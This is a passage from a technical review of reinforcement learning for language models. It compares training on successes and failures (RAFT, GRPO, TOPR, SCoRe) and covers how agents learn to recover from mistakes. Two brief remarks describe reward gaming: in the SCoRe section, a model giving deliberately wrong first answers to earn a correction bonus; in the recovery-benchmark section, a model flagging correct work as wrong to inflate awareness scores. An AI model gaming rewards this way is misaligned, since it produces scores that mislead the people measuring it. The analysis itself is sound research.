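| RAFT | Dropped | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Dropped | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed penalty | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Penalty relative to a critic | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Penalty relative to the group | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. The correction for outdated samples, combined with clipping, raised RAFT's score on the Qwen model by 3.8 points, more than the failure penalty added. Without clipping, the correction did worse than plain RAFT. The fixed penalty in REINFORCE hurt performance, since REINFORCE scored below RAFT++ on both models.

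Xiong and colleagues then removed different kinds of problems from REINFORCE's training batches for the Llama model. Dropping problems where every answer was wrong gave the largest improvement, while dropping problems where every answer was right helped little. Dropping both kinds produced a method that slightly outscored GRPO, with 56.4 on the Qwen model and 28.5 on the Llama model. They concluded that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores problems where every answer is wrong. RAFT ignores them too, since none of those answers pass its filter.

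This explanation is probably incomplete. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives zero weight to a group in which every answer fails, yet in their experiments a version of REINFORCE with only that change did not earn more reward, and it drifted further from the original model. It is still plausible that fixed penalties on problems the model can't solve do harm, since they don't point toward any better answer.

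RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations and ended up slightly behind. Its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also fell much faster. When Xiong and colleagues let token probabilities rise by up to 28% before clipping, instead of 20%, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ did better late in training. This suggests that part of the benefit of penalizing failures comes from keeping entropy higher, which a developer can also do in other ways.

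### Training on successes only or failures only

Accuracy on one attempt can hide a loss of variety in a model's answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested for this loss by training some models only on successes and others only on failures. Each batch contained 1,024 problems with eight answers each. The paper measured pass@k with up to 256 attempts per problem. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

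| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, training on successes raised pass@1 by 11 points, but the untrained model did better once each problem got four attempts. Training on failures raised pass@1 even more, and its score at 256 attempts was no lower than the untrained model's. The AIME results at 256 attempts are much less certain because that test has only 30 problems, so the gap between training on successes only and training on failures only is three problems.

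With fresh samples, failure-only training has the same expected gradient as success-only training, which makes its success less surprising. The differences in the table must come from details of training, such as noise and repeated updates on a batch.

Zhu and colleagues explain the effect on variety token by token. Suppose the model samples token $y$, which has probability $\pi_y$, and the attempt earns a reward $R$ of +1 or −1. The change in the score $z_v$ of each token $v$ is

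$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y,\\ -R\,\pi_y\,\pi_v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A success raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the logit of every alternative, including those that could also have led to a correct answer. A failure lowers the sampled token's logit and raises those of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. In the example below, the model samples the first of three tokens. The example uses a step size of 1 and omits the common factor $\pi_y$, which only scales the step.

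| | First token (sampled) | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the update | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After a success | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| After a failure | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

After the failure, most of the lost probability goes to the second token, which the model already gave a reasonable probability. The alternative thus depends on what the model has already learned. The factor $1-\pi_y$ also means that the penalty barely changes the probability of tokens that were already close to certain, such as those required by grammar, when they appear in a failed answer.

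Penalties don't always spread probability out, however. If the model had sampled the third token and failed, the same update would have raised the first token from 0.60 to 0.71 and narrowed the distribution. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that heavier penalties on unlikely tokens also lowered entropy in training, while heavier penalties on likely tokens raised it. Extra reward for unlikely tokens in successful answers raised entropy too. Success-only training therefore loses variety mainly because most of the successes it samples are ones the model already favors.

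Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode off, to see whether training would recover abilities that the model normally shows only with it on. Training on failures raised its MATH score to 94.0%, almost the same as the 94.5% it gets with thinking on, and GRPO reached 93.9%. Training on successes brought no improvement, probably because it reinforced the model's usual way of answering before a better but rarer one could become common.

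### Where later experiments disagree

Later studies mostly find that training only on successes narrows a model's outputs. They differ on whether training on failures alone is enough and how heavily to weight failures.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and got three different results:

- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B.** Successes only and failures only both helped, but less than using both. Failure-only training matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on pass@32 but did not beat it.
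- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.** This model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. Both one-sided methods made it worse.
- **Qwen3-8B-Base.** With successes only, the model learned to guess answers without reasoning. With failures only, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

The garbled text shows a weakness of failure-only training. If a penalty keeps moving probability away from likely tokens, some of that probability eventually goes to tokens that make no sense. Zhu and colleagues likewise saw performance decline when they continued failure-only training for hundreds of steps, but not when they included successes at one-tenth weight.

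*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result from training on failures with the same DeepSeek model. The model's average score on four tests outside the training domain rose from 59.8% to 64.7% after training on failures alone or on both failures and successes, but only to 61.3% after training on successes alone. On the 2024 AIME, training on successes alone lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 49.2%, while training on failures alone left it nearly unchanged at 54.9%.

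A difference in method could explain the conflict. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's advantages from the whole group before removing the successes, so groups in which every answer failed still had no effect. Tang and colleagues, following Zhu and colleagues, penalized every failure equally. If penalties on hopeless problems cause most of the harm, as Xiong and colleagues' experiments suggest, the two versions of failures-only training could easily have opposite effects.

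Studies that train on both successes and failures but vary their relative weight also differ in which weightings work well. The table shows the share of total weight given to successes in the settings that did well. For GRPO, this share is always 50%.

| Study | Share on successes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 9%, when half of all attempts succeed | Best pass@k on MATH up to 64 attempts |
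| Yu and colleagues | 9% | Better pass@k than GRPO, but a risk of collapse late in training |
| Tang and colleagues | 33% | Best validation results of the ratios they tried |
| Decugis and colleagues | 50% at first, then as low as 23% | Faster learning than any fixed setting |

Yu and colleagues also tried the opposite, multiplying the weight on successes by ten. Entropy fell sharply, and when given many attempts, the model did worse than one trained with GRPO. *EAPO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in open-ended question answering, where correctness is less clear-cut than in mathematics. A fivefold weight on negative samples gave the highest reward, but the reward fluctuated a lot late in training.

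Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against heavy penalties in *Don't Let Gains FADE*. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems, varying the size of the penalty while keeping the weight on successes fixed. With a heavy penalty, the models learned quickly at first, but later their reward and pass@100 fell and GRPO caught up.

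They traced this to how the weights changed. Failed programs differ from each other much more than correct ones do, so their contributions to an update largely cancel out, leaving what the failures have in common, such as a push against tokens that aren't code. With heavy penalties, the model kept getting better at one thing and stopped learning others, and 78% to 96% of the change in its output layer (measured by squared size) lay along a single direction. That share was about 61% when successes and failures had equal weight.

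This seems to contradict the finding that penalties preserve variety, but the two effects may appear at different times. Zhu and colleagues found benefits in fairly short training and a decline when they extended it, while Decugis and colleagues trained for tens of thousands of steps. If so, penalties should be heavier early on. Mu and colleagues tested such a schedule on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on failures alone for two stages and on both successes and failures for the third. The model averaged 49.6% across their tests, compared with 47.5% when all three stages used both. Decugis and colleagues recommend the reverse, starting with equal weights and increasing the penalty once entropy has fallen below a target, to speed up learning near the end. Nobody seems to have compared the two schedules on the same model and task.

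They also found that entropy didn't predict pass@100. Yu and colleagues report that directly encouraging entropy made performance worse and outputs repetitive. Entropy counts every kind of variation, including nonsense, so a method that maintains entropy may not preserve useful alternatives. Pass@k is better evidence of useful alternatives, although a high value at 256 attempts can come partly from lucky guesses.

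Dividing updates into successes and failures may be too crude. In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) estimated how training on each token in a batch affects the probability of the correct answers. Correct and incorrect answers both contained some tokens that raised this probability and some that lowered it, and a small minority of tokens had most of the effect. Training on that minority alone performed about as well as GRPO. Penalizing a whole failed attempt therefore combines useful updates with many that have little effect and some that hurt.

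All of these comparisons use single answers to mathematics, programming or written questions. Decugis and colleagues note that the balance might shift for agents, which receive feedback partway through a task.

### Penalties on stale data

Penalties are more dangerous when the model has changed since it produced the samples. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced them and $\pi$ the one in training. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no correction for the difference, training maximizes

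$$\sum_{\text{successes}} \mu(\tau)\log\pi(\tau) \;-\; \sum_{\text{failures}} \mu(\tau)\log\pi(\tau).$$

The part of the objective that comes from failures has no upper limit, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out. Halving the probability of a failed attempt adds the same amount to the objective whether it falls from 10% to 5% or from one in a million to one in two million. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability of failures that the model would never produce again, which also damages other outputs because they share the same parameters.

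Fresh sampling prevents this because an attempt that has become rare hardly ever appears in a new batch. In the example with two repairs, suppose a developer keeps training on one old batch with the original mix of outcomes. The push against quitting from training only on successes shrinks along with the probability of quitting, but with the average reward as the baseline, the push stays at −0.16 however rare quitting has become.

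The baseline thus does more than reduce noise on stale data. For rewards of 0 and 1, one can write the objective with baseline $b$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\bigl[(R(\tau)-b)\log\pi(\tau)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\bigl[R(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)\bigr] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the objective of filtered self-training. The second rewards the model for moving away from the policy that produced the data, as measured by KL divergence. When the samples are fresh, $\pi$ equals $\mu$ and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the two methods have the same gradient. Their gradients differ once an update moves $\pi$ away from $\mu$.

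The experiments in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* trained Llama 3 8B for one pass over 16 sampled solutions per GSM8K question. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs contained no usable answer. PPO stayed stable but made little progress, because clipping soon removed most of the data from the update. Training on successes alone was also stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than TOPR, the paper's method.

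TOPR keeps the failures but reduces their influence as they become less likely. It gives each success full weight and multiplies each failure's penalty by $\pi(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$, capped at 1, which limits the objective. A failed attempt that is now a hundred times less likely than when the model produced it gets one-hundredth of the original penalty.

With that protection in place, heavy penalties worked well. TOPR did best when successes had 10% to 20% of the total weight, and accuracy dropped markedly when they had more than half. If half the attempts in a dataset succeed, a 15% share gives each success a weight of 0.3 and each failure a weight of −1.7.

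Without such protection, it can be better to favor successes. AsymRE does this by lowering the baseline. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this amounts to adding some supervised training on the old policy's outputs, which keeps the model close to its data. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO on stale data. AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests and GRPO 46.4%. AsymRE did better on GSM8K and MATH but worse on AMC and both AIME tests.

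*ASymPO* (2026) describes the same imbalance in systems where sampling and training run at the same time, so samples always come from a somewhat older version of the model. Even if the advantages in a group sum to zero, outdated failures can dominate the loss once their probability has fallen far below what it was when they were sampled. To correct this, the method rescales each answer's loss by the answer's current log-probability.

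Training on old data can also collapse for reasons other than penalties. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B collapsed when samples were ten updates old, even though the method reweighted each sample by its change in probability and capped the weights. The paper attributes this to a few samples with very large weights dominating the update. Dropping failures would not remove that problem, because successes can have very large weights too.

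### What fresh data adds without penalties

Fresh data also reduces forgetting. *RL's Razor* trained Qwen 2.5 3B on chemistry questions and found this benefit with or without a failure penalty. Supervised training on outside answers caused more forgetting, and adding a penalty for another model's wrong answers barely helped.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain these results by how far each method moves the model. Discarding the current policy's failures yields the closest policy that always succeeds, as measured by the KL divergence from the new policy to the old. For a task the model solves 20% of the time, that distance is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. Equally correct answers from an outside source can be arbitrarily far away.

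Two further tests support this. In a small image-classification task, supervised training on the correct labels calculated to be closest to the original model's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other test, supervised training on the outputs of a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning preserved old skills as well as the reinforcement learning had. Forgetting depended on how close the training data were to the model's existing behavior, so supervised training can also preserve old skills if its data are close enough.

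The experiment compared the model's own fresh samples with off-policy data from outside sources, but it did not test the model's own older samples, which matter for filtered self-training. The earlier finding in *Retaining by Doing*, that a model forgot severely when it trained on outputs from its initial version, suggests that the protection against forgetting weakens as samples age. A developer who trains for a long time on one filtered batch may therefore lose some of that protection, even though the model generated every example.

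## Whether selecting successes teaches recovery from mistakes

Selecting successes teaches a model to recover from mistakes if some of its successful attempts contain a repair. The effect is often weak because most successful attempts go well from the start. Nobody seems to have trained the same agent with and without a failure penalty and compared how often it recovers, so the evidence comes from a calculation and from experiments on related questions.

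### A worked example

Suppose an agent fixing a bug makes a bad edit with probability 0.4. If it avoids the bad edit, it succeeds 90% of the time. After a bad edit, it repairs the damage with probability 0.2 and otherwise ignores the mistake. It succeeds 80% of the time if it repairs the damage and 5% of the time if it ignores the mistake. The table shows the expected outcomes of 1,000 attempts.

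| | Attempts | Successes | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bad edit | 600 | 540 | 87.1% |
| Bad edit, then repair | 80 | 64 | 10.3% |
| Bad edit, then pressing on | 320 | 16 | 2.6% |

Of the 620 successes, 80 contain a bad edit, and 64 of those also contain a repair. The success-conditioned policy therefore makes a bad edit 12.9% of the time, down from 40%, and repairs 80% of its bad edits, up from 20%. Together these changes raise the overall success rate from 62% to 87%, and either alone would have raised it to about 80%. So selection strongly favors recovery, even though the filter checks only the final result.

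Only about one kept attempt in ten contains a repair, so the model gets few examples of recovery, and the decision to repair may take up only a few dozen tokens in an attempt of many thousands. A developer who samples 100 attempts would expect to see about six successful repairs. If the agent repaired only 1% of its bad edits, about one kept attempt in 176 would contain a successful repair, and attempts that succeeded by luck despite an unrepaired bad edit would outnumber these by six to one. Even a round of training that reproduced the kept attempts exactly would then raise the chance of a repair from 1% to only 14%.

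The kept attempts that contain the bad edit also train the model to make it. The edit becomes rarer only because the 540 clean successes outweigh them. Masking the bad edit during training would avoid this. A model that fit the masked data exactly would never make the bad edit, and its chance of repairing one would still rise to 80%.

Each further round changes the agent less than the one before, as the next table shows. Its figures hold if the chances of success after a clean start, after a repair and after pressing on each stay the same from round to round.

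| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad edit | 40% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Chance of a repair after a bad edit | 20% | 80% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Overall success rate | 62% | 86.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |

Bad edits decline slowly after the first round because the agent has become better at recovering from them. Before training, a bad edit lowers the chance of success from 90% to 20%. After one round it lowers it only to 65%, and after two rounds to 79%. If the chance of a repair had stayed at 20%, the second round would have cut bad edits to 3.2% instead of 9.7%. Training therefore does less to reduce a mistake once the agent learns to fix it. The same is true of policy-gradient training on outcomes, since a repaired attempt earns the same reward as a clean one.

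A failure penalty wouldn't change the average direction of the first update here, but it would let the agent learn from more of its attempts. Of the 400 attempts with a bad edit, filtering uses only the 80 that succeeded. Subtracting a baseline from the reward penalizes failures, so the agent also learns from 304 attempts in which it pressed on and failed. If the choice between repairing and pressing on has its own adjustable scores, using the average reward as the baseline reduces the variance of the update to that choice by about 70%. The best argument for penalizing failures is therefore that the agent could need fewer samples to learn to recover.

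### Recovery trajectories and ordinary successes

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing how much ordinary successes teach a model about recovery. They collected 619 failed runs from six agents that operate a desktop computer. In each run, they found the earliest mistake the agent never undid, then replayed the run to a point up to 25 steps after it. An agent then took over, with the earlier steps in its context as though they were its own and no warning that anything had gone wrong.

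The mistakes in this benchmark are harder to notice than a failing test, which an agent usually sees as soon as it runs the test suite. Most are bad decisions, such as choosing a record from the wrong year, and the first clear evidence of a mistake came a median of 17 steps later. Hu and colleagues therefore measure awareness separately, as the share of runs in which the agent says early that something is wrong with the previous work.

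All six agents did badly. The best pass@3 was 25.5%, which GPT 5.5 achieved when it took control 20 steps after the mistake. By the same measure, GPT 5.5 solved 85% of the simpler tasks from which the researchers built the benchmark. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of those simpler tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of the mistakes in its own failed runs. Some of this gap comes from the test's design, because each agent starts from situations where it has already failed once, and a stronger agent's failures probably come from harder tasks.

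Noticing a mistake helped little. Averaged over the six agents, runs in which the agent noticed the problem succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the others. Agents often identified a problem but left the faulty data in place or fixed only some of its consequences.

Hu and colleagues also built a training set of 8,577 recovery trajectories. Each starts with the history of a failed run and continues with a successful recovery. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model they later trained, wrote most of the attempted continuations with the help of hints:

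1. The model gets up to eight attempts with a hint that identifies the faulty step.
2. If all eight fail, it gets eight more with a hint that also describes the evidence against that step.
3. If those fail too, it gets another eight with a hint that also lists the affected data.
4. If the model still hasn't succeeded, a teacher model makes one attempt with the most detailed hint.

A program checks each continuation, and the first one that completes the task goes into the training set. The researchers then remove the hint, along with anything in the continuation that reveals it. They compute the loss only on the continuation, so the model learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

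For comparison, they trained the same model on the same number of tokens from ordinary successful runs of the same tasks. The table gives the results in percent. The first three rows are averages over the takeover points in the model's own failed runs, and the last two are for ordinary tasks from a clean start.

| | No training | Ordinary successes | Recovery trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the earlier mistake | 19.9 | 23.6 | 35.2 |
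| Share of task requirements met | 5.0 | 10.7 | 16.1 |
| Task completed in at least one of three runs | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Clean start, MyPCBench | 9.2 | 13.8 | 24.5 |
| Clean start, Odysseys | 24.1 | 28.4 | 34.9 |

Training on ordinary successes produced about half of the improvement in partial completion but only a quarter of the improvement in awareness. This is roughly what one would expect if successful runs rarely contain a mistake that the agent later finds and fixes. It is strong evidence that the number of repairs in the data matters, but full recovery remained rare even after training only on repairs. When the model took over 20 or more steps after the mistake, it completed no tasks.

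The experiment doesn't show that filtered self-training could produce the larger gains by itself. The recovery trajectories depend on outside information, since the hints identify where the mistake is and the teacher supplies some of the solutions. As with STaR's rationalization, the model learns to write something it could produce only with help. The hints also yield solutions to tasks the model can't solve unaided, which could account for part of the gain on clean starts. It's also unclear whether the ordinary successes came from the model itself.

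Another problem is that every history in both the recovery data and the test contains a mistake. A model could therefore score better on awareness by flagging earlier work as wrong whether or not it is. The better results from a clean start suggest that any such tendency did little harm, but counting false alarms on histories without mistakes would settle the question.

The trained model also did better than two other agents on those agents' own failures. When it took over right after the mistake, it completed 16.6% of Kimi-K3's failed tasks, while Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. This comparison favors the trained model, because Kimi-K3 had already failed from these situations. Without results for the untrained model on the same failures, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the recovery training.

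### What reinforcement learning improves

Policy-gradient training seems to improve what an agent does after a mistake more than what it does the rest of the time. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and put the trained and untrained models in identical situations. In one task, FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. In the other, it writes a program, sees which tests fail and can revise the program several times.

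Both tasks allow a fairly objective score for a single action. For FrozenLake, the researchers calculated exactly how good each move was, assuming the best possible play afterwards. For programming, they ran the tests on each submitted program. They sampled 16 actions from each model in every situation and compared the models' average scores.

They then created error states by inserting a mistake. In FrozenLake, the mistake was a random move that took the agent further from the goal, and in programming, a smaller model altered the code so that it passed fewer tests.

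| | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model acts better in situations from ordinary runs | 46.8% of cases | 42.8% of cases |
| Trained model acts better just after an error | 67.3% of cases | 65.7% of cases |
| Untrained model succeeds from an error state | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model succeeds from an error state | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence of better recovery than they look, because the trained model also succeeds more often from an ordinary start. Comparing the first two rows is more informative. A general improvement in skill would also have improved the trained model's actions in ordinary situations, but those were slightly worse on average.

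The inserted mistakes, which the researchers call proxies, may differ from those an agent would make itself. The researchers also collected 191 partial runs that contained a real failed tool call, about half from each model, and let both models take the next action. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of these runs and the untrained model in 27.2%. This test was smaller, but the trained model again did better, as it did with inserted mistakes.

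The worked example partly explains why ordinary actions didn't improve. Once an agent can repair a mistake, outcome-based training does less to discourage it. But this doesn't explain why single actions got worse in the programming task, where the final success rate rose by 33 percentage points during training while the average score of a single submission fell by 10. One possible reason is that a failed submission carries no penalty and shows which tests fail, so an early program that passes few tests could be a sensible step toward a correct one.

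An agent that relies on revising its work needs enough turns to do so. With a quarter of the usual ten turns, the trained model solved 29.2% of the programming tasks within eight attempts, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model. With all ten, it solved 59.0%, compared with 48.3%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues then varied the number of turns during training. The resulting model solved 38.1% with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them, and the quality of its individual actions no longer declined. When turns are limited, the agent can't fix everything, so mistakes are again more likely to make it fail. A developer could vary the turn limit in filtered self-training for the same reason.

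The study's three algorithms (GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same situation) all learn from failures as well as successes, so the study can't isolate the effect of penalizing failures. The trained model may recover better because the penalty directly made it less likely to give up or press on after a mistake, or because training reinforced the repairs in successful runs, which filtered self-training would also do. A simple way to find out would be to add a version of GRPO that gives failures zero weight and repeat the same tests on error states.

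### Self-correction without feedback

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) tested whether filtered training could teach a model to fix its own answers without outside feedback, which language models were still poor at doing. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a mathematics problem, read an instruction saying there might be an error, and answered again without being told whether its first answer was wrong.

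This is harder than the task facing a coding agent. Feedback helped in later experiments by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*. Two newer models repeated their previous wrong answer 62.8% of the time when they saw it without feedback, and 35.9% of the time when they saw it with feedback.

Kumar and colleagues built two kinds of supervised data. For the first, they followed STaR: they sampled pairs of answers from the model, kept the pairs in which a wrong answer became right, and fine-tuned on them for three rounds. For the second, they joined a wrong answer to a separate right answer to the same problem, so that the pair looked like a correction. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right. Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning. The table gives the results in percent. Its last two columns show how often a wrong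 first answer became right and how often a right one became wrong.

| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Filtered corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| Filtered corrections and right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Constructed corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
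| Constructed corrections and right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Training on filtered corrections made the model slightly better at fixing wrong answers, but it also made the model change more right answers to wrong ones. This makes sense because every first answer in the training data was wrong, so the data had no examples of keeping a right one. Adding pairs with two right answers solved that problem, but the model then mostly kept its first answer and fixed even fewer mistakes than before training.

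Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. One is that the training data contain an older model's first answers. As training on the constructed corrections went on, the model got better at correcting those old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. The other is what they call behavior collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then changes it little or not at all. Training on fresh samples from the current model addresses the first problem but not the second.

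Plain reinforcement learning also failed to teach the model to correct its mistakes. Training it to maximize the accuracy of its second answer improved both answers but did not widen the gap between them. A model can earn the full reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating itself, and on the training problems this works as well as learning to correct mistakes. Policy-gradient training therefore improves recovery only if that is among the easier ways to raise the reward.

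SCoRe encourages recovery in two stages. In the first stage, it rewards only the second answer and strongly penalizes changes to how the model writes its first, so the model can improve only by correcting. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the second reward minus the first, so the model gains extra reward for fixing a wrong answer and loses the same amount for spoiling a right one. The accuracy of the first answer was 60.0% with or without the bonus, although a large bonus could in principle encourage deliberately wrong first answers.

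The second answer was 4.4 points more accurate than the first under SCoRe, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage also reduced the gain to 2.2 points and lowered the accuracy of the second answer from 64.4% to 58.4%. This is one of the few direct comparisons between filtered training and policy gradient on a task that requires recovery. But the swap changed several things at once, and Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to one of them, how fresh the samples were.

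SCoRe has had mixed results on newer models. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B with it and scored single answers to new problems in mathematics, programming and science. SCoRe raised the average from 59.4% to 60.7% on Qwen and lowered it from 59.9% to 59.3% on Olmo, while GRPO reached 63.1% and 60.4%. The models gave only one answer per problem, so these results show only that training for self-correction did little for the first answer. On a fixed set of problems with up to 24 checked attempts at each, SCoRe solved more than GRPO on both models, by 0.9 and 4.7 points.

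Chen and colleagues also tried removing the mistakes from successful corrections. They had each model revise its wrong answers using feedback, then rewrite the successful revisions as solutions that don't mention an earlier attempt. They fine-tuned each model on its rewrites that were still correct. Both models ended up slightly worse than before, at 58.2%, and lost more than seven points in mathematics. This is probably because the models had written the solutions with information they wouldn't have at test time.

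### Useful parts of failed attempts

Failed attempts also contain corrections of earlier mistakes, but filtering discards these corrections and GRPO makes them less likely. Several methods try to separate the useful steps of a failed attempt from the harmful ones.

The simplest approach is to keep the harmful steps in the context without training on them. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step of 10,000 software-engineering runs as good, unnecessary or harmful. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the runs, leaving the harmful steps out of the loss. The model could learn what to do after a mistake without learning to make it. The table shows the share of problems the model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Before training, it solved 7.0%.

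| Training data | Solved |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, harmful steps left out of the loss | 29.7% |
| All 10,000 runs | 28.5% |
| All 10,000 runs, harmful steps in failures left out | 32.2% |
| All 10,000 runs, harmful steps in all runs left out | 29.4% |

Training on the failed runs hurt performance when their harmful steps were included, but helped modestly when those steps were left out. The gain over training on successes alone was 1.3 points, some of which may come from the extra data, since the model had twice as many runs to learn from.

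The last row is surprising because, in the worked example, excluding a successful run's mistakes from the loss only helps. Inaccurate labels may explain the result. On 444 steps that the researchers labeled by hand, Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. Claude was told to compare each step with the shortest correct path, so it could easily count a detour that revealed a problem as harmful. In a successful run, such a detour may be part of the repair.

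Training on failed runs alone raised the success rate from 7.0% to 28.5%. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in mathematics when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 that ended in a wrong answer. The resulting model scored 41.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.8% after training on the same number of traces with right answers and 10.0% for the standard instruction-tuned version. The failed traces often contained checks, corrections and new approaches, and did so more often than the successful traces, partly because they were longer.

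In both experiments the failures came from another model, which could teach the student a better way of working even when its answers were wrong. The results therefore don't show that a model would benefit from imitating its own failures. If a model imitates the failures among its own fresh attempts, the gradient identity implies that the first step lowers its success rate.

A model can still learn from selected parts of its own failures. Yang, Ye and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned reasoning from R1, and divided each failed answer into steps. A language model and a process reward model judged every step. A step that followed a mistake counted as correct if it fixed the mistake or started a different approach. The policy-gradient update penalized steps that both judges considered correct less than the rest of the failed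 answer, or even gave them a small reward.

This method did best in their comparison on AIME and on a programming test. Fine-tuning on the successes alone lowered the model's AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points, and every method that used the failures scored higher. The researchers used one fixed set of samples and measured accuracy rather than recovery. Still, the method gives credit for the kind of repair that a score based only on the outcome would miss.

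### Training the step back

If successful runs contain too few repairs, a developer can also construct them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, did this for the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They took the opening of a correct solution and added a wrong step, followed by a special marker meaning "backtrack". They left the wrong step out of the loss, so the model learned to produce the marker after a mistake but not to make the mistake. Half of the 500,000 training examples were built this way, and the rest were correct solutions.

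At test time, a search program samples several continuations, removes the last step wherever the model has produced the marker, and samples again from there. With 32 samples and one such return, Llama 3.2 1B solved 73.5% of the problems, compared with 28.6% for a model that had trained only on correct solutions and wrote a single answer. Most of this gain came from sampling many continuations and ignoring those that contained the marker, since the same model solved 70.7% with 32 samples and no returns. Without the search, it solved 28.9%, hardly more than the model trained only on correct solutions. It had learned to recognize mistakes but needed the search program to benefit from this.

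The researchers then filtered the correct solutions the search had found and fine-tuned the model on them, which is filtered self-training with a search to improve the samples. After one round, the model's single-answer accuracy without search rose by about 40 points. The search had already cut the wrong steps out of these solutions, so this stage mainly taught the model to avoid mistakes in the first place.

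*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) goes further by building training examples from the model's actual failures. The model explores different ways of continuing a partial solution while a program checks every step. When a branch fails, the system, Pyligent, turns it into a training example in which the correct action is to return to an earlier point from which a solution is still possible. After each return, a short note about the failed branch stays in the context so that the model doesn't repeat it.

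The clearest test of Pyligent is a maze-like graph in which the model sees only the moves available from its current position. A move can look fine and lead to a dead end several steps later. Qwen3-0.6B solved none of these problems before training and never tried to go back. Fine-tuning on correct paths raised its success rate to 3.8%, and Pyligent raised it to 76.5%. Just under half of the times the Pyligent-trained model went back, it returned to the exact point where it had left the correct path.

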